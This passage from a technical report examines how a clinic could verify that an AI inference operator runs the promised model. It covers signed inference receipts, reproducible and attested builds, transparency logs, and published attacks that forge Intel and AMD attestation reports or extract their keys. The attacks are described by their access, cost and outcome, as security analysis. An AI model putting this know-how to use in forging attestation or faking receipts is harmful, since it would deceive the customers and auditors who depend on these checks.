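*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a format for such a record. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the IETF, not a standard. The July 2026 version expires on 6 January 2027. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, wrote the software that implements the format.

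The enclave creates a signing key that it may use only for receipts. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, the software puts the public key in a field of the signed document called user_data. Intel's report data has room for only 64 bytes, so the draft fills it with a hash:

report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ receipt key ‖ nonce ‖ other evidence)

The two keys in the formula are public keys, so one report can be used to verify both the connection and the receipts. The software writes the length of each variable part in front of it. Without these lengths, "ab" followed by "c" would give the same hash input as "a" followed by "bc", and two different sets of facts could share a hash.

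A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, which Tsyrulnikov sorts into three classes. For a self-asserted field, the only evidence is that the software reported it. An externally corroborable field can be checked against something the checker already holds, such as the original request. An attestation-corroborable field becomes evidence only after the checker has obtained the hardware's report, validated it, and compared the field with it. Here is a receipt for one of the clinic's summaries, with invented values. The example assumes that the developer computes the manifest's root hash by the method named in the receipt.

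| Field | Clinic's receipt | Class | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | operator.example | Self-asserted | The name the operator chose |
| Time issued | 2 October 2026, 09:14:07 | Self-asserted | The time on the server's clock |
| Receipt number | 7c40…e19b | Self-asserted | Lets a checker spot the same receipt twice |
| Format | AIR version 1 | Self-asserted | Which rules the checker should apply |
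| Nonce (optional) | 93fd…07c2 | External | To the clinic, that the software signed after the clinic chose this number |
| Model name | example-70b | Self-asserted | A label |
| Model version | 1.0 | Self-asserted | A label |
| Model hash | 5e1b…a904 | External | The software named the hash in the developer's manifest |
| Hash method (optional) | Hash of a manifest | Self-asserted | How to recompute the model hash |
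| Request hash | 2b6e…d415 | External | Which request the receipt refers to |
| Response hash | c8a1…3f70 | External | Which summary the receipt refers to |
| Report hash | 40d9…b6ee | Attestation | Which hardware report to fetch and check |
| Measurements | MRTD, RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Attestation | The software in the enclave, once they match that report |
| Policy version | policy-2026.09 | Self-asserted | A label |
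| Sequence number | 212 | Self-asserted | The receipt's claimed place in a series |
| Running time | 8,400 ms | Self-asserted | Little, though an odd value may justify a question |
| Peak memory | 61,000 MB | Self-asserted | Little, for the same reason |
| Security mode | production | Self-asserted | Nothing favourable; "evaluation" would mean that the clinic must reject the receipt |

The request and response hashes are stronger evidence than the model hash. The clinic has the request and the summary, so it can hash both and confirm which texts the receipt covers. It can only compare the model hash with the one the developer published, and a match is evidence about the model only if measured code controls or hashes the weights as they load.

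The request hash may also cover less than the clinic expects, because the server's software determines which bytes go into it. If the software hashes the request before adding the operator's system prompt, the receipt contains no evidence about that prompt. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version add separate hashes for the system prompt and retrieved documents, along with sampling settings such as temperature. The clinic would still have to trust the software to report all of these correctly. It couldn't confirm them by running the request again, since graphics processors don't reproduce their output exactly.

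Receipts can leak information too. If the clinic asks a yes-or-no question about a named patient, anyone who sees the receipt could hash likely questions until one matched. Mixing in a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but an auditor would then need the secret as well as the text.

### Checking the receipt

The draft sets out four stages, and a failure at any stage means rejection:

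1. Check the outer format and the signing algorithm.
2. Check the signature, before reading any of the fields.
3. Check that every required field is there, with the right length and no unknown additions.
4. Apply the clinic's own policy, for instance the expected model hash, the nonce it sent and a maximum age.

A receipt that passes is well formed and signed with some key, but an operator could produce one on a laptop. The draft therefore forbids presenting this result as proof that an enclave was involved.

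To tie an answer to the attested server, the clinic has to fetch the report whose hash appears in the receipt and validate it. The key that signed the receipt must be the one bound into the report, and every measurement in the receipt must match the report exactly. The clinic also compares the measurements with its reference values and rejects an enclave that is in debug mode or has outdated firmware. To guard against reused receipts, it needs either its own nonce or a record of the receipt numbers it has already seen.

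On Intel's platform, the draft requires the receipt to include only MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1. RTMR2 and RTMR3 are optional, even though they often identify the serving software, and the software that writes the receipt controls whether they are included. A receipt could omit both and still match the report in every value it contains, so the clinic's policy has to require the registers the clinic needs.

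Cyntrisec's own software performs the full procedure only on Nitro Enclaves. On Intel machines, its receipts refer to a report made when the server started, while a different report carries the signing key. Under the draft, that arrangement doesn't count as proof of an enclave. The receipts also leave out GPUs. An operator with an Intel server and eight GPUs could issue receipts today, but the clinic would need separate evidence for the GPUs and for the link between the signing key and the startup report.

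Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, instead has the provider publish its signing keys at a web address and sign a deployment record that contains the key, the hash of the weights and a hardware report. Each response then carries a signature in its headers. This is easier for customers to use, but neither of the draft's two checking procedures includes a step for validating the hardware report, so a clinic that followed them exactly would be relying on the provider's signatures. When a server streams its response word by word, the draft puts the signature on the whole text at the end. A doctor could therefore act on the first half of a summary before any software had checked it.

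### Old reports, borrowed nonces and missing receipts

Servers usually obtain their report at start-up, because making a new one for every answer would be slow. Suppose the clinic's server started on 1 September and signed the receipt above on 2 October. The report shows that an enclave with the right software held the signing key on 1 September, but not when the summary was written. The time in the receipt comes from the server's clock, which on Nitro Enclaves is the host's clock. Anyone who took control of the software after it started could also have signed receipts in advance with any date.

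The clinic uses a nonce to establish when the receipt was signed. It chose 93fd…07c2 just before sending the request and received the receipt seconds later, so the signature must have been made between those moments.

An auditor who reads the same receipt in December did not pick the random-looking number in it and can't tell when the clinic did. The clinic and the operator could have produced the receipt together the night before the audit. If they had entered it in a public log in October, the log's timestamp would show that the receipt existed by then, but not when the model ran.

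It is harder to establish that the receipts cover every answer. If the clinic sent 1,000 requests in September, and the operator answered 900 from the enclave and passed 100 to the 35 GB model, the enclave would issue valid receipts numbered 1 to 900 with no gaps. An auditor who saw only the receipts would find nothing wrong. Sequence numbers can reveal a missing receipt, but they restart whenever the software does, and they don't count answers produced outside the enclave. A public log doesn't help, because it can't contain a receipt that nobody submitted.

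The clinic can catch the substitution because it knows what it asked. If its software rejects every summary that arrives without a valid receipt for that request, it will reject the 100 substitutes immediately. An auditor could also find the 100 missing receipts by comparing the receipts with the clinic's list of requests, but would have to trust that the clinic kept the list honestly.

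## Where the expected measurements come from

The clinic's fifth premise is that the expected measurements are correct. An operator that supplies its own reference values could publish the hash of a machine image that serves the 35 GB copy, and every check described so far would pass. The clinic therefore needs to know who produced the reference values, how, and whether anyone else would have noticed a wrong one.

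| Source of the value | What the verifier does | What it learns about the running software | Whom it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source code with a reproducible build | Compiles the code and hashes the result | Which source code it came from | Its own computer and compiler |
| Published binary | Hashes the file | Which binary it is | Whoever compiled the binary |
| Attested build | Checks a hardware report about the compilation | Which source code it came from | The chip maker and the build software |
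| Vendor's number | Compares two hashes | That its hash is the one the vendor named | The vendor |

The vendor's reference value is the weakest of these. Imamura treats the developer who supplies it as a possible attacker, who might present a forged value, an old one, or one that belongs to different software. If the vendor also publishes the compiled program, anyone can hash it and compute the reference value independently. Specialists can also examine the program for unwanted behaviour, although machine code is much harder to read than source code.

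### Rebuilding the software from source

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. An auditor can then compile the published code, compute the launch measurement and compare it with the vendor's. If the two measurements match, the running software corresponds to the published source, regardless of who compiled it.

Reading the source code alone would not be enough. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders took over the company's build server and added their own code to its software updates (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, *Attestable Builds*, 2025). The source code never changed, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong, but an independent rebuild would have produced different bytes from the released update.

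Getting identical bytes is hard because compilers and packaging tools can record the time, the name of the folder they ran in, or the order in which a disk listed its files. Every component the software depends on has to be reproducible too. Hugenroth and colleagues report that Debian, a version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that didn't build reproducibly fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. Some steps can't safely be made reproducible. For instance, if a build signs one of its own parts, the signature usually contains a random number, and making that number predictable could expose the signing key.

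Meta is working on reproducible kernel builds for the enclaves behind WhatsApp's AI features. In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, a conference talk listed for October, Lilly (2026) argues that reproducibility is good practice for an ordinary kernel but essential for an enclave, because a measured hash means little unless someone can independently reproduce the expected value.

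Reproducible builds make the check possible, but someone other than the vendor still has to rebuild each release. The clinic is unlikely to do this itself. It could rely on an auditor, but it would need to know that the auditor had rebuilt the release now running, not an earlier one.

### Compiling inside an enclave

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for software that is too difficult to make reproducible. An enclave compiles the code, and the hardware signs a report that links the source to the binary. Their design works as follows:

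1. The build service starts a fresh enclave from a public image with a known measurement.
2. A small program in the enclave, the Enclave Client, opens a sandbox, a compartment that keeps the build away from the Enclave Client's own data.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and sends their hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts a source hash only once.
4. The sandbox runs the build and sends the hash of the finished binary.
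5. The Enclave Client asks the hardware for a report that covers the enclave's image, the source hash and the binary's hash.
6. The service publishes the report in a transparency log, and anyone who receives the binary can compare it with the report.

The sandbox is necessary because a build can run any code that the project contains. Without it, a malicious build script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless project. Even with the sandbox, the script can record a false hash for the binary, but users would detect the mismatch when they compare that hash with the binary they received.

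The prototype, which runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, compiled Clang, a large compiler project, without changes to its code or build scripts. It added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds about 14% longer, so a ten-minute build would take about twelve minutes. With a more strongly protected sandbox, builds took up to 68% longer. Whoever compiles the software spends this extra time once per release, and checking the result is almost instant.

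The clinic now needs a reference value for the build enclave, which looks like the original problem again. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first build image reproducible but leave that for later work. Arko and Asad (2026) describe Kettle, a system from their company, Confidential.ai, whose machine image is reproducible. An auditor can rebuild that image from public source and confirm its launch measurement. After that, the auditor can check any software compiled with that version of Kettle by verifying one hardware signature and comparing a few hashes, even if the software is not reproducible.

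Kettle writes a document that lists the source version, dependencies, compiler and output hashes, and puts the document's hash in the report data. Arko and Asad describe an inner sandbox as a longer-term goal. Kettle does not have one yet, so Hugenroth and colleagues' worry about malicious build scripts seems to apply to it.

Both designs depend on the chip maker. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest reducing that dependence by running the same reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers. If enclaves on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware all report the same binary, the result could be false only if all three were compromised. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores replacing the hardware report with a mathematical proof that a particular compiler produced the binary from the given source.

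### A public log of releases

The vendor could prepare a release for the clinic alone, with its own source code, an attested build and a valid signature. It would pass every check described so far. The clinic would not know that other customers were running something else, and auditors would never see the release. A transparency log addresses this by making every accepted release public.

The IETF's general design for such logs is called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The RFC Editor published the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. An issuer, such as the developer of the serving software, signs a statement about a release. A transparency service checks the signature, applies its published registration rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service. This receipt covers a software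 release, unlike an inference receipt, which covers an answer.

The receipt contains an inclusion proof, which works like the Merkle proof for one block of the model's files. The clinic's software hashes its own copy of the statement, combines the result with the hashes in the receipt, and compares the outcome with the root that the service signed. In RFC 9943's example, the log has eight entries and the proof contains three hashes. With ten billion entries, it would contain at most 34.

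Auditors also ask for a consistency proof, because an inclusion proof doesn't show that the service hasn't changed older entries. Suppose four more releases enter the eight-entry log. The new root is H(old root ‖ h8–11), where h8–11 is the hash covering the four new entries. An auditor who kept the old root needs only h8–11 to confirm that the first eight entries are unchanged.

A dishonest service could keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the clinic and the other to auditors. Independent witnesses can detect this by comparing the roots that different people receive. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that enough honest witnesses exist, and the clinic must assume this too.

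*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft, applies the idea to enclaves. Their Code Transparency Service records the code that confidential services run. Before sending any data, a client requires both an attestation report and a receipt for the measured code. The prototype registers 1,550 statements a second, so speed is probably not a serious obstacle.

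Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues aim for a permanent record that lets an auditor find out later who approved what code. They don't expect every user to read the code first, because reviewers miss serious flaws for years and cloud companies often update their services weekly, sometimes in a hurry to fix a security hole. In their example, a provider secretly directs one user's requests to an enclave whose software forwards them to a third party. If the user's client demands a receipt, the provider has to register that software in a public record, where an auditor may find it along with the provider's signature.

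This deters an operator who fears being caught, but it doesn't stop the first dishonest answer. The service can refuse a release that breaks a mechanical rule, such as a requirement that version numbers increase or that the build run in an approved enclave, but it does not judge whether the code is designed to deceive. RFC 9943 says that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". An operator could openly register an image that serves the 35 GB copy and get a valid receipt, and the clinic would be protected only if someone read the entry and understood it.

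### Tinfoil's chain from configuration to client

Tinfoil, whose Modelwrap tool ties the weights to the enclave, combines most of these methods. Tinfoil describes the following chain:

1. It publishes a configuration file on the code-hosting site GitHub, with hashes that fix the machine image and the model's weights.
2. When Tinfoil marks a new release, an automated job on GitHub builds the enclave image and computes the expected measurements.
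3. The job signs them with a short-lived Sigstore certificate that names the job, and the signature goes into Sigstore's public log, Rekor.
4. The customer's software fetches an attestation report from the enclave and checks it against AMD's root certificate, a copy of which is built into the software.
5. It fetches the signed measurements, checks the signature and compares them with the report.
6. It opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server holds the key named in the report.

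The build runs on GitHub's ordinary servers, so the signature alone shows only what GitHub's job produced. Tinfoil says the machine image is reproducible byte for byte, which would let an auditor check whether GitHub had altered it.

The customer's software checks an enclave running a router, which then checks the model's server. The router's measured program contains a fixed list that assigns a GitHub repository to each model name. Tinfoil's other systems provide the router with the set of servers but cannot change the repository list. For each server, the router looks up the repository's latest release, verifies the release's entry in Sigstore's log, and sends requests only if the server's measurements match the release's.

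This chain has a gap, because the router's list connects a model's name to a repository, not to a particular set of weights. If Tinfoil published a new release in that repository with four-bit weights, the router would accept it. The router's own measurement would not change, so the clinic's software would report no problem. The change would still be public, and anyone who compared the old and new root hashes would see it. The router publishes the current release and expected measurement for every model it serves, so the clinic can detect such a change by recording the release when it runs its tests and comparing it with the one now in use.

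Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, uses a similar chain with less open source code. When Apple announced the service in June 2024, it promised to put the measurement of every production release in a public log, publish the software images, and have its devices refuse any server whose software was not in the log. Researchers can therefore hash and inspect the binaries, but they cannot rebuild the whole system because Apple released the source code of only some components. Apple also designs the processors, runs the servers and writes the program that checks them, so the clinic could not rely on a separate chip maker instead of the operator.

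### Who compares the values

Model Vault Encrypted, a hosted service from the AI developer Cohere, has two ways of checking an attestation report, which correspond to the background-check and passport models that Birkholz and colleagues defined. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the choice depends on the processor. In both cases, the customer runs a small program called a proxy, which encrypts each request and sends it only if the check passes.

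On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background-check model, and the proxy is the verifier. The proxy challenges the server with its own nonce and checks the report against an approved policy. It uses NVIDIA's attestation service for the GPU, so NVIDIA is the only outside verifier.

On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. The server answers a challenge from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service, and receives a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the expiry time, the policy named in the token, and the link between the token and the server's encryption key. The clinic never sends the server its own nonce, so it knows only that the report was fresh when Intel examined it, possibly several minutes earlier.

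The passport model saves the clinic from having to interpret raw hardware reports, but the clinic has to trust that Intel's service made the comparison correctly. As some evidence of this, Intel lets a customer submit a token and receive proof, from another kind of Intel enclave, that the service ran unmodified code. This would help against a dishonest employee at the service, but it isn't an independent check on Intel, since the proof depends on Intel's hardware.

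With either model, the policy comes from Cohere, which also wrote the serving software and the proxy. Cohere publishes each policy in a signed, logged release and says its software is open and reproducible. An independent party could therefore rebuild the software and confirm the policy's measurements. If nobody has done so, the clinic is relying on measurements supplied by its operator, even though Intel or NVIDIA has signed part of the result.

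### Old releases and old firmware

Suppose version 5 of the serving software has a flaw that lets one customer read another's requests, and the developer publishes version 6 to fix it. The operator could keep running version 5 or go back to it later, which security engineers call a rollback attack. Version 5's signature is still valid, and its log entry is permanent by design.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose two defences. The developer can give each statement an expiry date and renew it only while the release is still safe. Alternatively, the log can issue a new receipt showing that no later statement has replaced this one. A receipt might prove that the developer registered version 5 three months ago and that it was still the latest version yesterday. If the operator has to fetch a new receipt every day, the clinic's information would be at most a day old.

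An ordinary inclusion proof doesn't show that a statement is the latest one. Under SCITT, an issuer can replace a statement by registering a newer one about the same product, but a client that checks only the old receipt won't detect the replacement. RFC 9943 also warns that log entries may not be in the order their issuers signed them, so the client should compare version numbers instead of log positions.

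Tinfoil runs caches that supply customers with signed measurements, and points out that a cache can withhold material but cannot forge it. Withholding may still be enough to cause a rollback. If a client accepted whichever release the cache presented as the latest, a cache could make it accept version 5 by withholding version 6.

The clinic may not want the model itself to update automatically, because it tested release R and a newer release could summarise records differently. A sensible policy might therefore fix the root hash of the weights but let the serving software move to newer approved versions. The clinic would change that hash only after repeating its tests, or after the developer had withdrawn R.

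Firmware needs a similar policy, because the chip maker can't remove an old version from every machine. If someone steals a chip's key, the manufacturer can put that chip's certificate on a revocation list, which Imamura says a verifier should check. If a flaw affects every chip with a certain firmware version, the verifier can raise the minimum version it accepts. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also accept only processors known to be in a particular data centre.

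Raising the minimum firmware version locks out every honest operator that has not yet updated, so verifiers may be slow to do it. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a policy that sets a minimum version for AMD machines. On Intel machines, outdated firmware produces only a warning, and Cohere tells customers with sensitive work to read the relevant security notices. A clinic that handles patient records should probably enforce a minimum version itself and accept an occasional interruption.

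If a compiler turns out to contain a backdoor, every program compiled with it is suspect. Each build report in Hugenroth and colleagues' log identifies the tools used, so an investigator can find the affected binaries and publish revocation notices for them. As with a new version of the serving software, the notices protect only clients that look for them.

### Clients that never check

The software that Tinfoil and Cohere provide to customers runs the check automatically. If a clinic wrote its own program to contact the server and left out the check, it would get the same summaries and no error message, so a doctor reading them could not tell that the check had not run.

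Cohere's web application shows a green shield beside each protected model, but Cohere warns that this display is not linked to the customer's own connection. The shield could be correct about one server while the clinic's requests went to another.

The clinic also gets its checking software from the company it is checking. A faulty or dishonest update could skip a comparison and report success, as the early version of the model-signing tool did by accident. The clinic can reduce this risk by staying on one version and having someone review each update, or by using checking software from another supplier.

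Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect a few organisations to audit the log on behalf of all users. These audits help a user only if that user's client rejects unlogged releases. If the clinic's client does not, the operator can keep an honest release in the log for the auditors and send the clinic's requests to software that none of them has seen.

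## When the hardware's report cannot be trusted

The clinic's sixth premise is that the hardware's report is true, and much of the evidence for the other premises depends on it. The measured software, the root hash of the weights, the key for the encrypted connection and the key that signs receipts all reach the clinic in an attestation report or rely on one. An operator who can forge that report can fill in every value the clinic expects and answer from an ordinary machine running the 35 GB copy.

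Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published about ten ways to defeat Intel's or AMD's protections. Some need a device attached to the server's memory, while others need little more than control of the host's software. The clinic's operator may have both kinds of access, because it runs the servers and may own the building.

### Keys from fully updated Intel machines

The attack closest to the fraud the clinic fears became public on 28 October 2025. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets an attacker watch the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers assembled their set-up from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000, and companies that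 build on enclaves had often argued that it needed an expensive laboratory.

The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. With this access, Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel machine's Provisioning Certification Key. Attestation depends on this key both for TDX and for SGX, Intel's older technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The extraction was possible because Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes, so someone who can't decrypt them can still recognise a repeated value. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier that required current firmware would have accepted it.

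With such a key, the clinic's operator could pass every check in the attestation exchange. The signature would lead back to Intel, and the measurement would match because the operator had copied the reference value. The operator could sign a new report for each nonce the clinic sent and put the public key of its ordinary server in the report data.

Chuang and colleagues also bypassed the GPU's attestation. They attacked dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX enclaves, and found that they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did not need a key from an NVIDIA chip. The enclave's measured software normally ties NVIDIA's report to Intel's, but a forged Intel report can list that software when it isn't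 running.

The result on AMD's hardware was narrower. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature that stops the host's software from reading an enclave's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone who taps the memory directly. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside an AMD enclave. These keys belong to the software in the enclave, not to the chip, so they can't sign a hardware report. But if the clinic's server signs its receipts with such a key, an operator could extract it, leave the genuine enclave running, and sign receipts for answers from another machine. A stolen connection key would also make relay attacks possible.

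### How one key affects machines it never ran on

A verifier usually checks whether a report's signature traces back to the manufacturer, not which processor made it. Intel certifies a key for each machine, and that key signs the measurement, which is just a number. Anyone who extracts the key can therefore sign a report about any software, supposedly running in any enclave. Chuang and colleagues forged their reports without using an enclave.

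The risk grows with the number of machines whose keys a verifier accepts. Suppose each key has leaked with probability p, independently of the others, and the verifier accepts n keys. The chance that an attacker has a usable key is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, the chance is 63%. If the clinic accepts only eight named machines, the chance falls to about 0.08%.

These figures are invented, and they apply to a stranger who has to find a leaked key. An operator can choose one of its own servers and extract the key, so for that server p may be close to 1. Reducing n helps the clinic only if the operator can't reach the machines that remain on the list.

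Forgery also harms honest operators. A forger's reports contain the same values as their true ones and an equally valid signature, so the clinic can't tell honest operators from forgers by the reports alone.

Sharing a secret among machines creates a similar problem. Secret Network's blockchain uses SGX enclaves to keep its contracts confidential, and all the machines that validate transactions share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a single machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which ended confidentiality for the whole network.

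### Cheaper boards and newer memory

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack by the same group on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts WireTap's cost at about $1,000. It also describes Battering RAM, an attack that costs under $50 and can alter the data the processor reads as well as observe it. Battering RAM can read and write the memory of SGX enclaves on Intel machines and falsify attestation on AMD machines.

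DDR5, the newer memory in current servers, blocks the technique behind Battering RAM. In September 2026, another group published DDRop, an attack that gets around this. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the board used in the attack costs under $200, and the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. DDRop affects TDX, the server version of SGX, and SEV-SNP.

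DDRop exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness, which means the processor can't tell current encrypted data in memory from an old version, because both decrypt correctly. On an up-to-date TDX system, the researchers used this to overwrite an enclave's launch measurement, so that a virtual machine controlled by the attacker could pass as a trusted one. They also read an enclave's memory and switched it into debug mode, but they showed these two results only under TDX's default memory protection, not its stronger optional mode.

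The forgery makes a genuine processor sign a false measurement, without extracting its key. The operator would have to tamper with the machine that produces the report, whereas the Intel key extracted in TEE.fail can be used from anywhere.

### Breaks that need no access to the memory bus

An operator may not need to tamper with the hardware to cheat with an AMD server. In 2026, researchers published at least five attacks on SEV-SNP that begin with control of the hypervisor. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so these attacks defeat a protection it is meant to provide.

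Fabricked, Staleus and Mior all let the host falsify an attestation report and turn on debugging in a running enclave. Fabricked requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard firmware that starts the machine. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*, 2026). Staleus requires control of only the hypervisor. Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026) reports a 100% success rate and confirms it on one AMD processor from each of the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations.

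Mior needs the hypervisor, the motherboard firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which a server built to run large models will already have. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests on a Zen 5 processor. In one, the researchers read and changed an enclave's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The clinic's operator could run its 35 GB copy under the measurement of the genuine serving software in the same way.

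StackWarp and Skyfall leave the report true but can still defeat the clinic's purpose. *StackWarp*, from the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA, describes an attacker who changes what a program inside the enclave does without reading its memory. The researchers bypassed password checks and ran their own code in the kernel, the most privileged part of the virtual machine. An operator who did this after launch could make the server load another model, and the launch measurement would still be correct.

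Skyfall leaks data from inside the processor. Its discoverers, at ETH Zurich and Google, used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine, though they had modified the machine's kernel to pause when the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could reach the same moment using an existing technique. If a similar attack exposed an enclave's receipt-signing key, the operator could sign false receipts.

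All five attacks concern AMD, but this is only weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Staleus does not apply to TDX because Intel's design, unlike AMD's, does not depend on a separate security processor. But Schlüter, Wech and Shinde say they turned to AMD because Intel's mechanism for checking a machine's internal connections is proprietary and undocumented, so analysing it was infeasible. AMD publishes more documentation and some source code, so outside researchers can find more of its mistakes.

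AMD's account of Fabricked is milder than the researchers'. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists only an effect on integrity, while Schlüter and colleagues report that they could both read and change an enclave's memory. For the clinic's question about identity, integrity matters more than confidentiality. AMD's description mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD also issued firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

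### What has a fix

The table gives the position in mid-November 2026.

| Attack | Access and cost | Main result | Products | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical, about $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical and software, under $50 | Control of SGX memory; false AMD attestation | Third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
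| TEE.fail | Physical and software, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; keys of software in AMD enclaves | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop | Brief physical access and software, under $200 | False launch measurement on TDX | TDX, server SGX, SEV-SNP | Both vendors' existing exclusions appear to cover it |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Attacker's code runs in the enclave | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode in July and October 2025; fixes for embedded chips due April 2026 |
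| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | False reports, debug access | Confirmed on Zen 5 | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | False reports, debug access | Confirmed on Zen 4 and 5 | In scope; AMD issued an advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a plug-in device | False reports, debug access | Confirmed on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 suspected | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware due December |
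| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Secrets from the enclave's saved state | AMD EPYC server processors | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware due November |

The Hacker News (2026) gives the dates for StackWarp. For enclaves with strict integrity needs, CISPA advises operators to consider switching off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

A fix that AMD has released may not be on the clinic's server yet. AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, who build it into their own updates, which the operator then has to install. This can take months. For Mior's fix, AMD dated the SEV firmware 12 August but planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. A clinic that demanded the complete fix in September would probably have had to stop using affected AMD servers.

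If the clinic asked the operator whether it had installed the update, it would again be relying on the operator's word. The attestation report can provide better evidence. After researchers at Google found that a host could load malicious microcode, AMD released an update that made its fix visible in attestation, so software inside an enclave could confirm it. AMD's signing keys depend on the firmware version, so a minimum version in the clinic's policy is still useful against a host that can falsify an enclave's measurement.

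The fixes may also leave similar flaws in place. AMD's security processor fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already broken SEV-SNP on all three generations that support it by corrupting this table. Fabricked did so in another way, and Mior in a third way unrelated to Fabricked's fix. The clinic therefore has some reason to expect that a fully updated AMD server has another flaw of this kind.

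### Why a patch does not repair old reports

Suppose the clinic has kept a receipt from March 2026, when the server that issued it was vulnerable to Fabricked. The operator has since updated the server. An auditor who checks the old report in December will find a valid signature and the right measurement, but a forged report from the same server would contain both. No later test of the report can show whether it is genuine. The auditor can read the firmware version and conclude that the operator could have forged the report.

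An auditor should doubt every report from firmware affected by Fabricked, including reports made before the attack became public. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the attack in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. During those eight months, a verifier would have accepted reports from vulnerable machines without a warning, and someone else could have found the flaw even before August 2025.

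Anyone who holds an extracted key can also create backdated reports. A public log entry from March would rule out a later forgery, but the report could already have been forged when it was logged. The clinic's nonce has the same limit, because an operator who already had the key could have signed the nonce as soon as it arrived.

The old receipt no longer proves which model ran, but it is still a statement signed by the operator's system, and the clinic could use it in a contract dispute. A clinic that expects audits should store the full hardware report with each receipt, because it will need the firmware version in that report to work out which answers a newly published flaw affects.

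### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD say that interposer attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections. *TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025) applies Intel's earlier statement about WireTap and Battering RAM to the newer TEE.fail attack. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (AMD, 2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (AMD, 2025) says the same about Battering RAM.

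The engineering case for this position is reasonable. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger memory protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server design supports up to 1 TB. The clinic's 140 GB of weights are more than 250 times the old limit, so the stronger design would have been little use for a model of this size. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has told them it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors with a microcode update. The researchers call for work on encryption that combines strong protection with support for large memory.

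The companies also sell these processors mainly for data centres, where a cloud company controls who can enter. A bank that rents an enclave there may worry about hackers or a dishonest remote administrator, but it may reasonably trust the cloud company to keep out anyone who would attach a circuit board to the servers.

Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let any machine join from anywhere if it presents a good attestation report. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem, uses TDX in a business that handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

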